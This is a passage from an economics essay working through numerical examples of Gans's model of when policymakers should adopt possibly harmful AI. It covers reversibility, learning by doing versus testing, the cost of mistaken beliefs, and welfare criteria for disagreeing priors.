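| First period | 10 | 5.9 | −2.3 |
| Second period, safe technologies | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Second period, harm noticed in time | −60 | −21.1 | −14.8 |
| Second period, harm missed | 0 | −24.4 | −37.8 |
| Total after discounting the second period | 19 | 28.0 | 8.8 |

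The optimist gives up about 4 in the first period by holding back and gains about 13 in the second. Full adoption would reveal all 30 harmful technologies, but the knowledge would be useless because everyone would already be using them. If 59% of the economy adopts, the policymaker discovers only 18 of the 30 but can keep the other 41% of the economy from using those 18.

The harm from the other 12 goes unnoticed in the first period, and the policymaker then extends those technologies to everybody. These mistakes do more damage than being stuck with the harmful technologies that were caught. Expanding is still worth the risk, because the chance of harm falls to 15% after a quiet first period. The pessimist's largest loss also comes from missed harms. The pessimist expands after a quiet period with 46% adoption, even though the probability of harm is still 23%.

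*Economic Policy*'s plain-language account says that Gans's result reverses the precautionary argument, leaving no reason to delay and a new reason to accelerate. This is accurate when adoption is reversible, as the account mentions earlier. An optimist who cannot withdraw the technology has a good reason to adopt only part of it at first, even though nobody can learn anything without using it. But the optimist should not pause altogether, because zero adoption followed by full adoption is worth 0.09, less than half the value of adopting everything at once and ignoring the possibility of learning.

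### How far the two effects reach

Precaution and adopting to learn both apply to a limited range of beliefs. The next table gives the best first-period adoption in the running example, with the expected value of the decision in brackets.

| Prior | Nothing to learn | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% (0.76) | 100% (1.12) | 100% (0.76) |
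| 0.25 | 100% (0.475) | 100% (0.925) | 78% (0.497) |
| 0.30 | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.73) | 59% (0.280) |
| 0.35 | 0% (0) | 100% (0.535) | 46% (0.088) |
| 0.37 | 0% (0) | 100% (0.457) | 42% (0.017) |
| 0.40 | 0% (0) | 100% (0.34) | 0% (0) |
| 0.50 | 0% (0) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |

When adoption is irreversible, optimists with a prior of up to b/(d + δ(d − b)), or 0.208, adopt everything. This is the same cut-off as in the earlier case where researchers find out for certain by the end of the first period, although the evidence comes from a different source. The cut-offs match because a policymaker who is about to adopt everything can hold back the last 1% of the economy with little loss and learn almost for certain from the other 99% whether the technology is harmful.

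The pessimists' range ends more abruptly. As the prior rises from one third, the best trial shrinks gradually from 50% of the economy to 41%, then drops to zero at a prior of about 0.375. It drops because a pessimist runs a trial only in order to expand if no harm appears. Under the original belief, that expansion loses δ(μd − b) in the second period, and a small trial produces too little evidence to make up for the whole loss.

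To find where a trial stops paying, put the best x back into the formula for expected value. For a pessimist this gives

δμ(d − b)x² − δ(μd − b),

which has to be at least zero. Now write r for the ratio of μd − b, the expected first-period loss on one unit, to δμ(d − b), the later loss that a warning could prevent. The best trial is then x = (1 − r)/2, and the condition becomes (1 − r)² ≥ 4δr. The largest r that satisfies it is

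r = 1 + 2δ − 2√(δ(1 + δ)),

and the corresponding limit on the prior is

μ = b / (d − rδ(d − b)).

With δ at 0.9, r is about 0.185 and the limit is 0.375.

Gans's 2024 draft gives a higher limit, (1 + 2δ)b/((1 + δ)d + δb), which is 0.424 in the running example. A pessimist whose initial probability of harm is below this limit, and who has already run the trial, would want to expand if no harm appeared in the first period, but the trial may not have been worth running. Suppose a policymaker starts at 0.40 and lets 36% of the economy adopt, which is the best trial size under this plan. If no harm appears, the probability of harm falls to 30%, and expanding is right. But the plan as a whole loses 0.086 on average, so it is worse than refusing the technology, which loses nothing.

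The draft's formula for partial adoption also has the wrong numerator, b(1 − δμ) instead of δμ(d − b). It gives 158% adoption at a prior of 0.208, where adoption reaches 100% according to the same proposition. The draft's later expression for the marginal return to adoption is correct and leads to the correct formula above.

When adoption is irreversible, a longer future makes pessimists only slightly more willing to adopt. If the second period counts for ten times as much as the first, their cut-off rises from 0.375 to 0.396, and it can't exceed 4b/(3d + b), or 0.40, however long the second period lasts. With reversible adoption, the same change raised the cut-off from 0.487 to about 0.85. The effect is smaller here because a longer future increases the losses from a harmful technology that nobody can withdraw in the same proportion as the gains from a safe one.

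Weighting the second period tenfold brings optimists and pessimists even closer together. The policymaker at 0.30 should adopt 51% and the one at 0.35 just under 50%. In choosing x, they disagree only about the first-period gain or loss, which is now too small to matter much. They would still make different choices above 0.396, where the pessimist refuses to adopt.

Both kinds of policymaker benefit greatly from being able to withdraw the technology. This ability raises the expected value from 0.280 to 0.73 at a prior of 0.30, and from 0.088 to 0.535 at 0.35, a gain of about 0.45 in each case. The result supports a recommendation in Gans's commentary that governments look for ways to make AI adoption more reversible, including institutional and infrastructure reforms.

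### Why the trials are so large

Gans's other recommendation in the commentary is to run more small-scale experiments, which would identify harms while the damage can still be limited. His own model doesn't support this very well. When adoption is reversible, the best experiment covers the whole economy. When it is irreversible, the pessimists who experiment at all let between 41% and 50% of the economy adopt. The smallest share of the economy worth including in a trial is √(δ(1 + δ)) − δ, where δ is the discount factor. How harmful or useful the technology is affects who should run a trial, but not this minimum. Even with δ as low as 0.5, the minimum is 37%.

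The trials are large because of the assumption that the chance of noticing harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. A trial on 5% of the economy would therefore miss 95% of harmful technologies. If the pessimist starts with a 35% probability of harm and sees none after such a trial, the probability falls only to 34%, still above the dividing line. The trial also loses about 0.005 over the two periods because the adopters cannot go back.

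A small trial is worth much more if its chance of revealing harm exceeds its share of the economy. Suppose a trial in a carefully chosen 5% of the economy would expose a harmful technology nine times in ten. For the same pessimist, this trial would be worth 0.49, more than five times the value of the 46% trial. Whether small experiments are a good idea therefore depends on how well the effects on a few users predict the effects on everyone.

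At the end of their paper, Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help society learn about misuse in general, or teach a particular sector how to use the technology safely, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. They leave the question to future work, and add that early adoption may also increase the risks. Experimenting in one sector makes sense if its harms would look much the same elsewhere. Trying chatbots in one school district can reveal something about schools in general, but probably not much about elections.

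Gans also considers more than two periods. A pessimist might then begin with some adoption, expecting several rounds of observation to give them enough confidence to expand. The early adoption would be a way of investing in learning, much like running a laboratory. More rounds would make it easier to start small, since a modest trial that found no harm could lead to a larger trial rather than straight to adoption across the whole economy. The two-period model has no such middle step, which is another reason its trials are so large.

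### If testing can find the harm

In Gans's lab learning, tests reveal harm with a fixed probability λ, whatever the level of adoption. Spitzer and Talley (2014) earlier explored a similar idea in *On Experimentation and Real Options in Financial Regulation*, which compares regulators who study a rule in advance with those who try it out in the field. They find no principled reason to rule out field experiments, though they think regulators are plausibly too eager to run them and judges too reluctant to allow them.

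Suppose λ is 0.5, so that tests would expose half of all harmful technologies by the end of the first period, and that adoption is irreversible. If the policymaker plans to expand after a clean test, expected welfare is

x(b − μd) + δ[b − μd + μλ(d − b)] − δμλx(d − b).

The middle term is the value of having the test results, and doesn't depend on x. An extra unit of adoption brings b − μd in the first period and adds δμλ(d − b) in expected losses from being stuck. For the optimist at 0.30, these are 0.10 and 0.27, so the best choice is to adopt nothing and wait for the results, which is worth 0.36. For the pessimist at 0.35, adoption brings an expected loss in both periods, so the pessimist also waits, which is worth 0.27.

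Both policymakers are better off than with learning by doing, which gave them values of 0.280 and 0.088, even though the test misses half of all harmful technologies. For the policymaker at 0.30, any test that catches more than about 35% of harmful technologies is better than learning from use. For the one at 0.35, the threshold is about 21%. Even a mediocre test is worth having because, when evidence comes from use, adopters bear the harm while they reveal it and can't go back afterwards. This is a reason to pay for better tests, and Gans also thinks that making lab learning more precise could be a fruitful direction for policy.

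Partial adoption also disappears. Every unit has the same expected gain and cost, so the policymaker adopts everything or nothing in the first period. Adopting the technology in half the economy makes sense only for a policymaker who needs the adopters for evidence. With λ at 0.5, optimists with a prior below 1/3.9, or about 0.256, adopt everything at once, and all other policymakers wait. Pessimists with a prior below 0.5 adopt after a clean test, and those with a higher prior never adopt.

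When adoption is reversible, test results don't affect the first-period choice. Policymakers can undo any adoption that turns out to be a mistake, so the optimist at 0.30 adopts everything while the tests are running, for a total value of 0.46. The pessimist at 0.35 still waits, because adopting early would lose 0.05 per unit and reveal nothing that the tests wouldn't.

Regulators will often have both tests and early users to learn from, as in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model. The running example can include both under the simple assumption that they reveal harm independently, so a harmful technology goes undetected with probability (1 − λ)(1 − x). With λ at 0.5 and irreversible adoption, the optimist at 0.30 then adopts the technology in about 19% of the economy in the first period, which raises the expected value slightly, from 0.36 to 0.37. The pessimist at 0.35 still adopts nothing.

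When both tests and use can reveal harm, a pessimist should adopt to learn only if the tests would miss more than half of all harmful technologies. If the technology is harmful, the tests miss it with probability 1 − λ, and the first few adopters then provide useful evidence. With probability λ the tests catch it, so the evidence from use was unnecessary and the adopters are stuck with a harmful technology. When λ is one half, these effects cancel, leaving only the first-period loss. If the tests catch only one harmful technology in five, the pessimist at 0.35 should let about a third of the economy adopt. This is worth 0.134, compared with 0.081 from waiting for the tests alone.

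Independence is a strong assumption, and Koh and Sanguanmoo deliberately avoid it because new information may change how people interpret what they saw earlier. For example, a laboratory result that looked harmless might look like an early symptom once users' reports come in. Early adoption and testing would then each make the other more informative, and a pessimist might have reason to allow some use even when tests are fairly good.

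Tests work better for some kinds of harm than for others. Gans expects them to work where the process researchers study in the laboratory stays the same once the product is in use, as with drugs, medical treatments and building codes. He thinks the same approach could cover AI used in those areas. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond, because researchers can identify only a technology's direct effects in a laboratory, not what happens after everyone has adjusted to it.

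When harm shows up only through use, testers can reach the wrong answer in either direction. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change behaviour once a whole population uses it. In schools, generative AI may at first make assessment harder and discourage students, but later give them new and more personal ways to learn. Testers who saw only the early effects might hold back a tool that does no lasting harm. In Gans's formula, a test never raises a false alarm, so the schools example falls outside the model, and the values of 0.36 and 0.27 are probably too high for harms of this kind.

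### What Gans means by "accelerate" and "delay"

Gans sums up the four combinations of learning and reversibility in a table. The version below adds first-period adoption for the running example, calculated from the formulas with λ = 0.5 for learning by waiting.

| Kind of learning | Adoption | Effect of learning, according to Gans | Optimist at 0.30 | Pessimist at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | (baseline) | 100% | 0% |
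| By doing | Reversible | Accelerate | 100% | 100% |
| By doing | Irreversible | Delay if optimistic, accelerate if pessimistic | 59% | 46% |
| By waiting | Reversible | Same | 100% | 0% |
| By waiting | Irreversible | Delay if optimistic, same if pessimistic | 0% | 0% |

The baseline is what the same policymaker would do in the first period if no evidence would ever arrive. Gans defines the effect of learning by the marginal return to first-period adoption, which is the welfare that one more unit brings. Learning accelerates adoption if it raises this return and delays adoption if it lowers it. The optimist in the second row counts as accelerating because learning raises the return by 0.54 at a prior of 0.30, even though adoption was already at 100% and could not rise.

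For the same reason, the entries don't apply to every optimist or pessimist. When policymakers learn by doing and adoption is irreversible, optimists below 0.208 don't delay adoption and pessimists above 0.375 don't accelerate it. When adoption is reversible, pessimists above 0.487 refuse the technology, as they would with nothing to learn.

"Same" refers only to the first period. When learning comes by waiting, the pessimist at 0.35 adopts nothing at first, with or without tests. But there is an 82.5% chance that the tests find no harm, and the pessimist then adopts everything. Without tests, the pessimist would never adopt.

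When Gans concludes, in the abstract of the published article, that learning by doing "generally favours acceleration", he is comparing a policymaker who can learn with one who can't. The baseline is not how fast companies and consumers are already adopting the technology, because his model has a single policymaker and no market. If firms left to themselves would take adoption to 80% in the first period, the pessimist at 0.35 would want to slow them down to 46%, even though the table shows this policymaker accelerating. The optimist at 0.30, whom the table shows delaying, would let them reach 59%.

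## What does it cost to start from the wrong belief?

The best level of adoption depends on a probability that nobody can measure precisely. If a policymaker acts on a different prior than a better-informed policymaker would, the loss is the difference in expected welfare between the better-informed policy and the one chosen, calculated with the better-informed prior.

The table below shows how much a policymaker loses by starting from the wrong belief in the running example, where adoption is irreversible and evidence comes only through use. Under the cut-offs found earlier, a policymaker with a prior of 0.20 adopts the technology across the whole economy at first, one with a prior of 0.30 adopts it in 59% of the economy, and one with a prior of 0.40 does not adopt it at all.

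| Policymaker's prior | First-period adoption | Loss if 0.20 is correct | Loss if 0.30 is correct | Loss if 0.40 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 0.30 | 59% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0 |

The largest loss, 0.76, comes from refusing a technology that is worth adopting everywhere. Adopting one everywhere when it should be refused leads to a loss of 0.38. If 0.40 is the correct value, each unit of adoption loses 0.20 per period, and a policymaker who has already adopted the technology everywhere can't undo it.

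The losses in the middle row are small because the policymaker can still respond to the evidence. If 0.20 is correct, holding back 41% of the economy loses 0.16 in the first period but recovers 0.09 in the second, when some harmful technologies have been identified. If 0.40 is correct, nearly all of the 0.12 loss occurs in the first period. A policymaker who wanted to minimize the worst possible regret would therefore choose the 59% trial from these three policies.

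Learning by doing also reduces the loss from small errors in belief. With nothing to learn, a policymaker who believes 0.35 when 0.30 is correct refuses the technology and loses 0.19. With learning by doing, the same policymaker adopts 46% instead of 59% and loses about 0.01. If adoption were reversible, all three policymakers in the table would adopt the technology fully at first, so their disagreement would cause no loss.

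### Why the table is not a verdict for optimism

In the corners of the table, the loss from too much pessimism is twice the loss from too much optimism because of the probabilities chosen. The optimist's prior of 0.20 is twice as far from the threshold of one third as the pessimist's prior of 0.40. If the pessimist's prior were 0.467, the two priors would be equally far from the threshold, and either mistake would cause a loss of 0.76.

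The comparison also changes with the damage, d. In the next table, the priors stay at 0.20 and 0.40, and both policymakers choose the best policy for each level of damage.

| Damage d | Adoption at 0.20 | Adoption at 0.40 | Loss from believing 0.20 when 0.40 is correct | Loss from believing 0.40 when 0.20 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 78% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
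| 4 | 69% | 0% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 50% | 0% | 1.04 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When d is 4 or 5, wrongly believing 0.20 leads to a larger loss than wrongly believing 0.40. Greater damage makes the technology less valuable even if 0.20 is correct, so refusing it gives up less. It also increases the loss from adopting the technology if 0.40 is correct, and the optimist's smaller trial only partly offsets this. When d reaches 6, both policymakers refuse the technology, so their disagreement no longer matters.

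A policymaker who refuses the technology can lose at most the benefits of a safe one, which are 1.9 over the two periods. A policymaker who fully adopts a harmful technology loses 1.9 × (d − b), which is 3.8 when d is 3 and about 36 when d is 20.

Gans suggests investing in ways to limit the damage from AI, such as social security, tools against misinformation and cybersecurity. If such measures lowered d from 3 to 2, they would also greatly reduce the loss from mistaken beliefs. Lowering d from 4 to 3 would have a mixed effect, because a pessimist who still refused the technology would be giving up more.

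### The trap of refusing to learn

A policymaker who puts the probability of harm at 0.20 when it is really 0.40 soon learns whether the technology is harmful, because everybody is using it. Out of a hundred such technologies, 40 turn out harmful instead of the expected 20. By then it is too late to reverse their adoption, but a regulator who saw this record would know to be more careful with the next hundred.

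A policymaker who puts the probability of harm at 0.40 when it is really 0.20 gets no evidence to correct that belief, because nobody is using the technology. If the same two-period decision came up every year with a new technology, this policymaker would refuse every time, even though 80% of the refused technologies would have been safe. Refusing is reasonable given the policymaker's belief, because at a prior of 0.40 even the best trial loses on average.

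How many pessimists refuse to experiment, and so keep their original beliefs, depends on how much a small trial can reveal. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a developer and the public also keep their original beliefs if a release produces no information. But the chance of getting information can rise steeply with the first few users, and in the limiting case a tiny sample is enough. With the earlier 5% trial that exposes nine in ten harmful technologies, policymakers would refuse to experiment only if their priors were above about 0.72, rather than 0.375.

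Learning by waiting removes the trap because evidence arrives even if nobody adopts the technology. Suppose again that tests catch half of all harmful technologies by the end of the first period, and that using a technology reveals nothing more about its harms. The losses from mistaken beliefs are then as follows.

| Policymaker's prior | First-period adoption | Loss if 0.20 is correct | Loss if 0.30 is correct | Loss if 0.40 is correct |
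|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 0.30 | 0% | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The policymaker who puts the probability of harm at 0.40 now waits for the test and, if it is clean, lowers that probability to 0.25 and adopts the technology throughout the economy. If the correct probability was 0.20, the loss from the delay is 0.22, compared with 0.76 when the policymaker never learned anything. The loss from too much optimism rises from 0.38 to 0.56, because the optimist commits the whole economy before seeing a test result that would have been worth waiting for.

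A more extreme pessimist may need several rounds of testing. Each clean round halves the odds of harm if the tests are independent, so a policymaker who starts with a 0.80 probability of harm reaches the dividing line after three rounds and 0.20 after four. With enough clean rounds, any pessimist can change their mind except one who is certain of harm.

### What makes a probability correct

The loss tables treat one probability as correct, although any particular technology is either harmful or safe. For a regulator who judges many similar products, such as drugs, a correct probability can mean a frequency. If about 20 in 100 products with the same test results later prove harmful, 0.20 was a good prior for each of them. General-purpose AI has no such set of comparable cases, so a correct probability has to mean the one the available evidence best supports, and well-informed people can disagree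 about what that is.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, doubt that anyone can determine, or even define, the probability of a war breaking out in the Middle East next year as they can for a fair coin toss. They note that climate predictions vary too, despite a large body of solid science. But they reject the view that such probabilities are just mathematical devices with no meaning of their own. People ask experts for probabilities and criticise each other's probabilities as unreasonable, but they rarely do either with tastes. For example, someone planning to retire to Greenland in twenty years would want a climatologist's estimate of how much the ice will have warmed.

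Their distinction between tastes and estimates matters for the loss tables, because a policymaker can lose 0.76 by holding the wrong belief only if beliefs are estimates. One estimate can be better than another even if no one can say for certain which is better. The tables are then most useful for showing which disagreements cause large enough losses to justify more research.

### Whose beliefs should measure welfare

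Acemoglu and Lensman, like Gans, measure expected welfare using the policymaker's own belief. This gives a definite answer but doesn't explain why the policymaker's belief should count for more than anyone else's. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) point out in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* that a planner often finds it as hard as everyone else to tell which belief is right.

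In a society of one optimist with a prior of 0.20 and one pessimist with a prior of 0.40, who share gains and losses equally, a policymaker who uses the optimist's prior adopts everything, and one who uses the pessimist's adopts nothing. One compromise is to average the two priors, which gives 0.30 and a 59% trial. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives axioms under which society must average its members' beliefs in this way and add up their utilities on a common scale.

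Other reasonable-sounding principles rule out averaging the beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with experts' disagreement about AI and studies a planner who fears that everyone's model may be wrong. Under one natural set of conditions, this planner adopts a single person's belief and never a mixture, because the planner sees a mixture as a statistical artefact, less informative than the models it combines. In the society of two, that would mean acting on 0.20 or on 0.40, and the loss table shows how large the loss could be if the planner picks the wrong one. Averaging limits the loss to 0.12 whichever of the two is right, which seems a good reason to prefer it here.

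#### The belief-neutral criterion

Brunnermeier and colleagues avoid choosing a belief. They illustrate the idea with a bet between two economists, Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, about the filling of a pillow. Joe was 90% sure it was natural, and Bob was 90% sure it was artificial. The loser would pay the winner $100, but they could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would have to replace it for $50. Each expected to make $35. An observer who doesn't know what is in the pillow can still see that together they will be $50 worse off.

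Under the *belief-neutral criterion*, one policy is superior to another if it gives at least as much total expected welfare under every reasonable belief, and more under at least one. The reasonable beliefs are normally those that people hold and all weighted averages of them, so for the optimist and the pessimist they run from 0.20 to 0.40. The table gives the expected welfare of five policies at each end of that range if evidence comes only from use. Each policy's expected welfare changes linearly between the ends, so a policy that is better at both ends is better throughout.

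| Policy | Value at 0.20 | Value at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everything now | 0.76 | −0.38 |
| Adopt 59%, then expand unless harm appears | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Adopt 36%, then expand unless harm appears | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| Adopt nothing now, then everything | 0.36 | −0.18 |
| Refuse in both periods | 0 | 0 |

The criterion rules out only one of the five policies, which is to pause for one period and then adopt everything. That policy is worse than either trial, whoever is right about the harm, because policymakers learn nothing from the pause. The criterion can't rank the other four because the optimist and the pessimist rank them in opposite orders.

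If tests can find half of all harmful technologies, waiting for the result and adopting the technology fully if it is clean is worth 0.54 when the probability of harm is 0.20, and 0.18 when it is 0.40. This is better than permanent refusal under every belief in the range, so the policymaker can reject refusal without deciding whether the optimist or the pessimist is right.

When the criterion gives no guidance, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in the market. For a technology that companies are already selling, this means letting adoption go ahead, which is the pessimist's least preferred policy in the table. The advice is neutral between beliefs only if leaving the market alone does not favour one side.

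The criterion also assumes that the planner knows some people's beliefs are distorted, for example by overconfidence. If the optimist and the pessimist both underestimate the harm, the correct probability lies outside the range. Brunnermeier and colleagues allow a planner who suspects this to widen the range, but the criterion can then usually rank even fewer policies.

#### No-betting Pareto dominance

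Economists usually call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Gilboa and colleagues think this standard is less convincing when people agree to a change only because their beliefs are incompatible. Economists call such agreement *spurious unanimity*. For example, two people who bet on the price of oil both expect to win, but at least one of them must have the wrong probability.

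Under *no-betting Pareto dominance*, everyone affected must prefer the new policy given their own beliefs, and there must be some single belief under which they would all prefer it. The oil bet fails because there is no single belief under which both sides would expect to gain. An investment in a start-up can pass even if the founder is more confident than the investor, because both would want the deal if they shared the founder's optimism.

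The pessimist, who puts the probability of harm at 0.40, objects to full adoption without compensation, so there is no unanimity and the criterion does not rank adoption against refusal. The optimist could offer to pay the pessimist 0.60 if the technology proves harmful. Before any payment, each person's half of the outcome is a gain of 0.95 if the technology is safe and a loss of 1.90 if it is harmful. With the payment, the pessimist expects to gain 0.05 compared with refusing the technology, and the optimist expects to gain 0.26. Both would also expect to gain if they shared the optimist's belief, so adoption with compensation meets the criterion.

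The test can still detect a wager hidden in such a deal. Suppose the optimist instead pays 3 if the technology is harmful and receives 1.60 if it is safe. Both sides again expect to gain, but the pessimist can expect to gain only if the probability of harm is above 37%, and the optimist only if it is below about 34%. No single probability meets both conditions, so the deal fails the test.

No-betting Pareto has a weakness: it accepts any shared belief that supports the deal, even a mistaken one. If 0.40 is correct, full adoption with the smaller payment still loses 0.38 in total, and the compensation only moves part of that loss from the pessimist to the optimist. The belief-neutral criterion does not rank this deal against doing nothing. A policymaker who worries that both people are wrong has reason to prefer the belief-neutral criterion, while one who wants to respect a voluntary agreement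 may prefer no-betting Pareto. Neither criterion settles the original dispute between full adoption and refusal, so a policymaker who has to decide it still needs their own belief or a rule for combining other people's.

### When citizens misjudge the risk

Sometimes the policymaker has good evidence that the public is wrong. In *Trouble in Happyville*, Portney (1992) imagines a town of 1,000 adults who believe that a natural substance in their drinking water is causing cancer. Each would pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The world's ten best risk assessors would stake their reputations on the substance being harmless, but the residents distrust officials and remain frightened. Portney asks readers whether the yearly benefit of cleaning the water is $1 million, nothing, or something in between.

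The cost seems to depend on whose beliefs are used to measure welfare. Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Regulation in Happyville*, call a director *populist* if they maximise welfare using the citizens' beliefs and *paternalistic* if they use their own. A populist director has a clear reason to pay for the cleanup. More surprisingly, a paternalistic director may also pay for it, because they must account for how citizens respond to regulation.

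Suppose the frightened residents spend $300,000 a year on bottled water, but would drink from the tap again if the town built a treatment plant costing $200,000 a year. The plant makes nobody healthier, but it saves the town $100,000 a year, so even a director who is certain the water is safe should build it.

An earlier working paper, *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* (2002), found that in many situations the best change in policy depends on the size of the gap between the regulator's and the citizens' beliefs, regardless of which is higher. A regulator therefore can't assume that an overconfident public calls for stricter rules and a fearful one for looser rules.

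Adopting to learn also depends on how citizens respond. Suppose the policymaker's prior is 0.20, the public's is 0.40, and any harm falls on the people who use the technology. Even if the policymaker allows it everywhere, nobody will adopt it, because people expect to lose by using it. No evidence will appear, so the public's pessimism will go uncorrected, as the policymaker's own pessimism did before. The policymaker could pay people to take part in a trial, or pay for tests that require no users. But tests would change the public's mind only if people trusted the testers, and in Happyville ten clean results had no effect.

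## When does adopting in order to learn stop working?

A pessimist who adopts to learn accepts an expected loss now for evidence that could change a later decision. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly the evidence arrives, what damage the trial does, and whether anyone can still act on evidence of harm. Below, we change these assumptions one at a time in the running example.

### Many small steps instead of one large trial

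The trials in the two-period model are large partly because the policymaker gets only one chance to learn. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) studies users who learn continuously. In its example, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium batteries for its A350 after lithium-ion batteries were suspected of causing fires in a series of incidents on Boeing's 787.

In the simplest version of their model, a good technology never breaks down, while a bad one in full use breaks down at random at a rate of λ per year. A single breakdown proves that the technology is bad, so users return to the safe alternative.

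To apply this to the running example, let b and d be yearly amounts and r the yearly discount rate. The policymaker adopts everything and withdraws at the first sign of harm. A safe technology is then worth b/r in total. A harmful one loses d − b a year until someone notices, which comes to (d − b)/(r + λ) on average. Adoption is worthwhile if

(1 − μ)b/r ≥ μ(d − b)/(r + λ),

or

μ ≤ (r + λ)b / (rd + λb).

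This is the cut-off for reversible adoption in Gans's model, with λ/r in place of δ. The cut-off is 0.487, as before, if λ/r is 0.9, and 0.85 if λ/r is 10. At a discount rate of 4%, universal use would take about 28 years on average to reveal a harmful technology if λ/r is 0.9, and two and a half years if it is 10.

Even with more periods, a policymaker below the cut-off adopts the technology fully at once, because halving adoption would halve both the yearly loss and the speed of learning. The trial is limited in length rather than size, since it ends as soon as harm appears. A pessimist who starts a trial never goes back to refusing unless harm appears, because each month without harm makes the technology look safer.

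If good technologies also break down occasionally, one failure does not prove that a technology is bad. Keller and Rady show that users should sometimes continue after a failure. Because they can continue, they are willing to start using the technology with a more pessimistic belief about it than if they had to stop at the first failure.

Adopting in small steps becomes useful when adopters can't go back. *Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) models adopters who are permanently committed but keep producing evidence for everyone else. A planner can therefore let a few people adopt, watch them for as long as necessary, and then let more adopt. As in Gans's two-period model, learning leads this planner to allow more adoption when the technology looks bad and less when it looks good.

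The running example can include this kind of learning. Suppose the policymaker can raise adoption, x, at any moment but never lower it, and a harmful technology reveals itself at a rate λx. Expected welfare is then the integral over time of

e^(−rt) × [(1 − μ)bx − μS(d − b)(x + (λ/r)x²)],

where S is the chance that a harmful technology has shown no harm so far. S falls at a rate λx. The x² term is the cost of being stuck: alarms arrive at a rate λx, and each leaves x adopters losing d − b a year for ever. Solving this numerically gives the starting levels below, next to those from the two-period model.

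| Prior | Two periods, δ = 0.9 | Gradual steps, λ/r = 0.9 | Two periods, δ = 10 | Gradual steps, λ/r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 59% | 47% | 51% | 22% |
| 0.35 | 46% | 19% | 50% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Highest prior at which any adoption is worthwhile | 0.375 | 0.37 | 0.396 | 0.57 |

Small steps can replace one large trial if evidence arrives quickly relative to the discount rate. A policymaker with a prior of 0.50 would refuse every trial in the two-period model, but when the ratio of these rates, λ/r, is 10, they should let 7% of the economy adopt and expand gradually if nothing goes wrong. When evidence arrives slowly, pessimists who would run a single trial start smaller if they can move in steps, but no other pessimists become willing to start. Optimists are also more cautious when they can move in steps, starting smaller whether evidence arrives quickly or slowly.

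In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) prove that investing gradually is the best strategy only under some conditions on how the speed of learning rises with adoption.

### Harm that appears years later

We have assumed so far that any harm revealed by use shows up in time for the next decision, but some harms take longer. Suppose that a trial covering a share x of the economy exposes a harmful technology in time with probability θx rather than x, where θ (theta) is between 0 and 1. The damage is the same as before, but it is more likely to stay hidden until after the second-period decision.

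With irreversible adoption, expected welfare becomes

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμθ(d − b)x(1 − x).

θ affects only the learning term, so when θ is low, policymakers learn less from adopting the technology but face the same losses if it is harmful.

| θ | Optimist at 0.30 | Pessimist at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 42% |
| 0.4 | 73% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 0% |

The pessimist gives up the trial once θ falls below about 0.43. The optimist becomes less cautious, because holding back part of the economy is useful only if a warning comes in time to protect it. So as harm takes longer to appear, both return to what they would do if there were nothing to learn, and the gap between them widens again.

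A delay does less to discourage a trial if the policymaker can withdraw the technology while waiting for the results. Suppose the reversible case has a third period, and harm from first-period use appears only at the end of the second. The pessimist at 0.35 should adopt everything in the first period, withdraw it in the second, and bring it back in the third if no harm has appeared. This plan is worth −0.05 + 0.81 × 0.65, or about 0.48. Using the technology in the second period as well would lose another 0.045, and any evidence from that use would come too late to inform the third-period decision. An optimist would keep using the technology during the wait, because each period of use has a positive expected value.

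More pessimistic policymakers can't wait as long for the harm to appear. With a prior of 0.45, a trial loses 0.35 at the start, and the later chance to use the technology for one period is worth 0.55 before discounting. If the harm takes four extra periods to appear, discounting reduces that value to about 0.32, which is less than the initial loss, so the trial is no longer worthwhile.

Late harm is especially dangerous if the policymaker assumes that no visible harm means the technology is safe. Laiho and colleagues describe a model by Liski and Salanié in which a growing stock triggers a catastrophe once it passes an unknown threshold, but only after a random delay. The policymaker may already have crossed the threshold before any harm appears. The formula for updating beliefs after a period without harm has to allow for this delay, or the policymaker will expand too soon.

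### Harm from the speed of adoption

A fast trial can do damage even if the technology itself is harmless. In *Too Fast to Adjust*, the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati models an economy in which AI eventually takes over a fixed share of jobs. Faster adoption makes more people lose their jobs at the same time, although the total number who lose them stays the same.

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve with speed κ (kappa). If automation eventually replaces a share i of jobs, job losses peak at iκ/4 of the workforce per year. With i at 40% and κ at 0.2, the peak is 2% of the workforce per year, and doubling κ raises it to 4%.

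Displaced workers join a retraining system with limited capacity. Some retrain and find non-routine work, while others give up and leave the labour force permanently. Workers are more likely to give up when the system is overloaded and when wages in the jobs they are training for are low. Fast adoption overloads the system, and it lowers those wages by sending many retrained workers into the same jobs at once.

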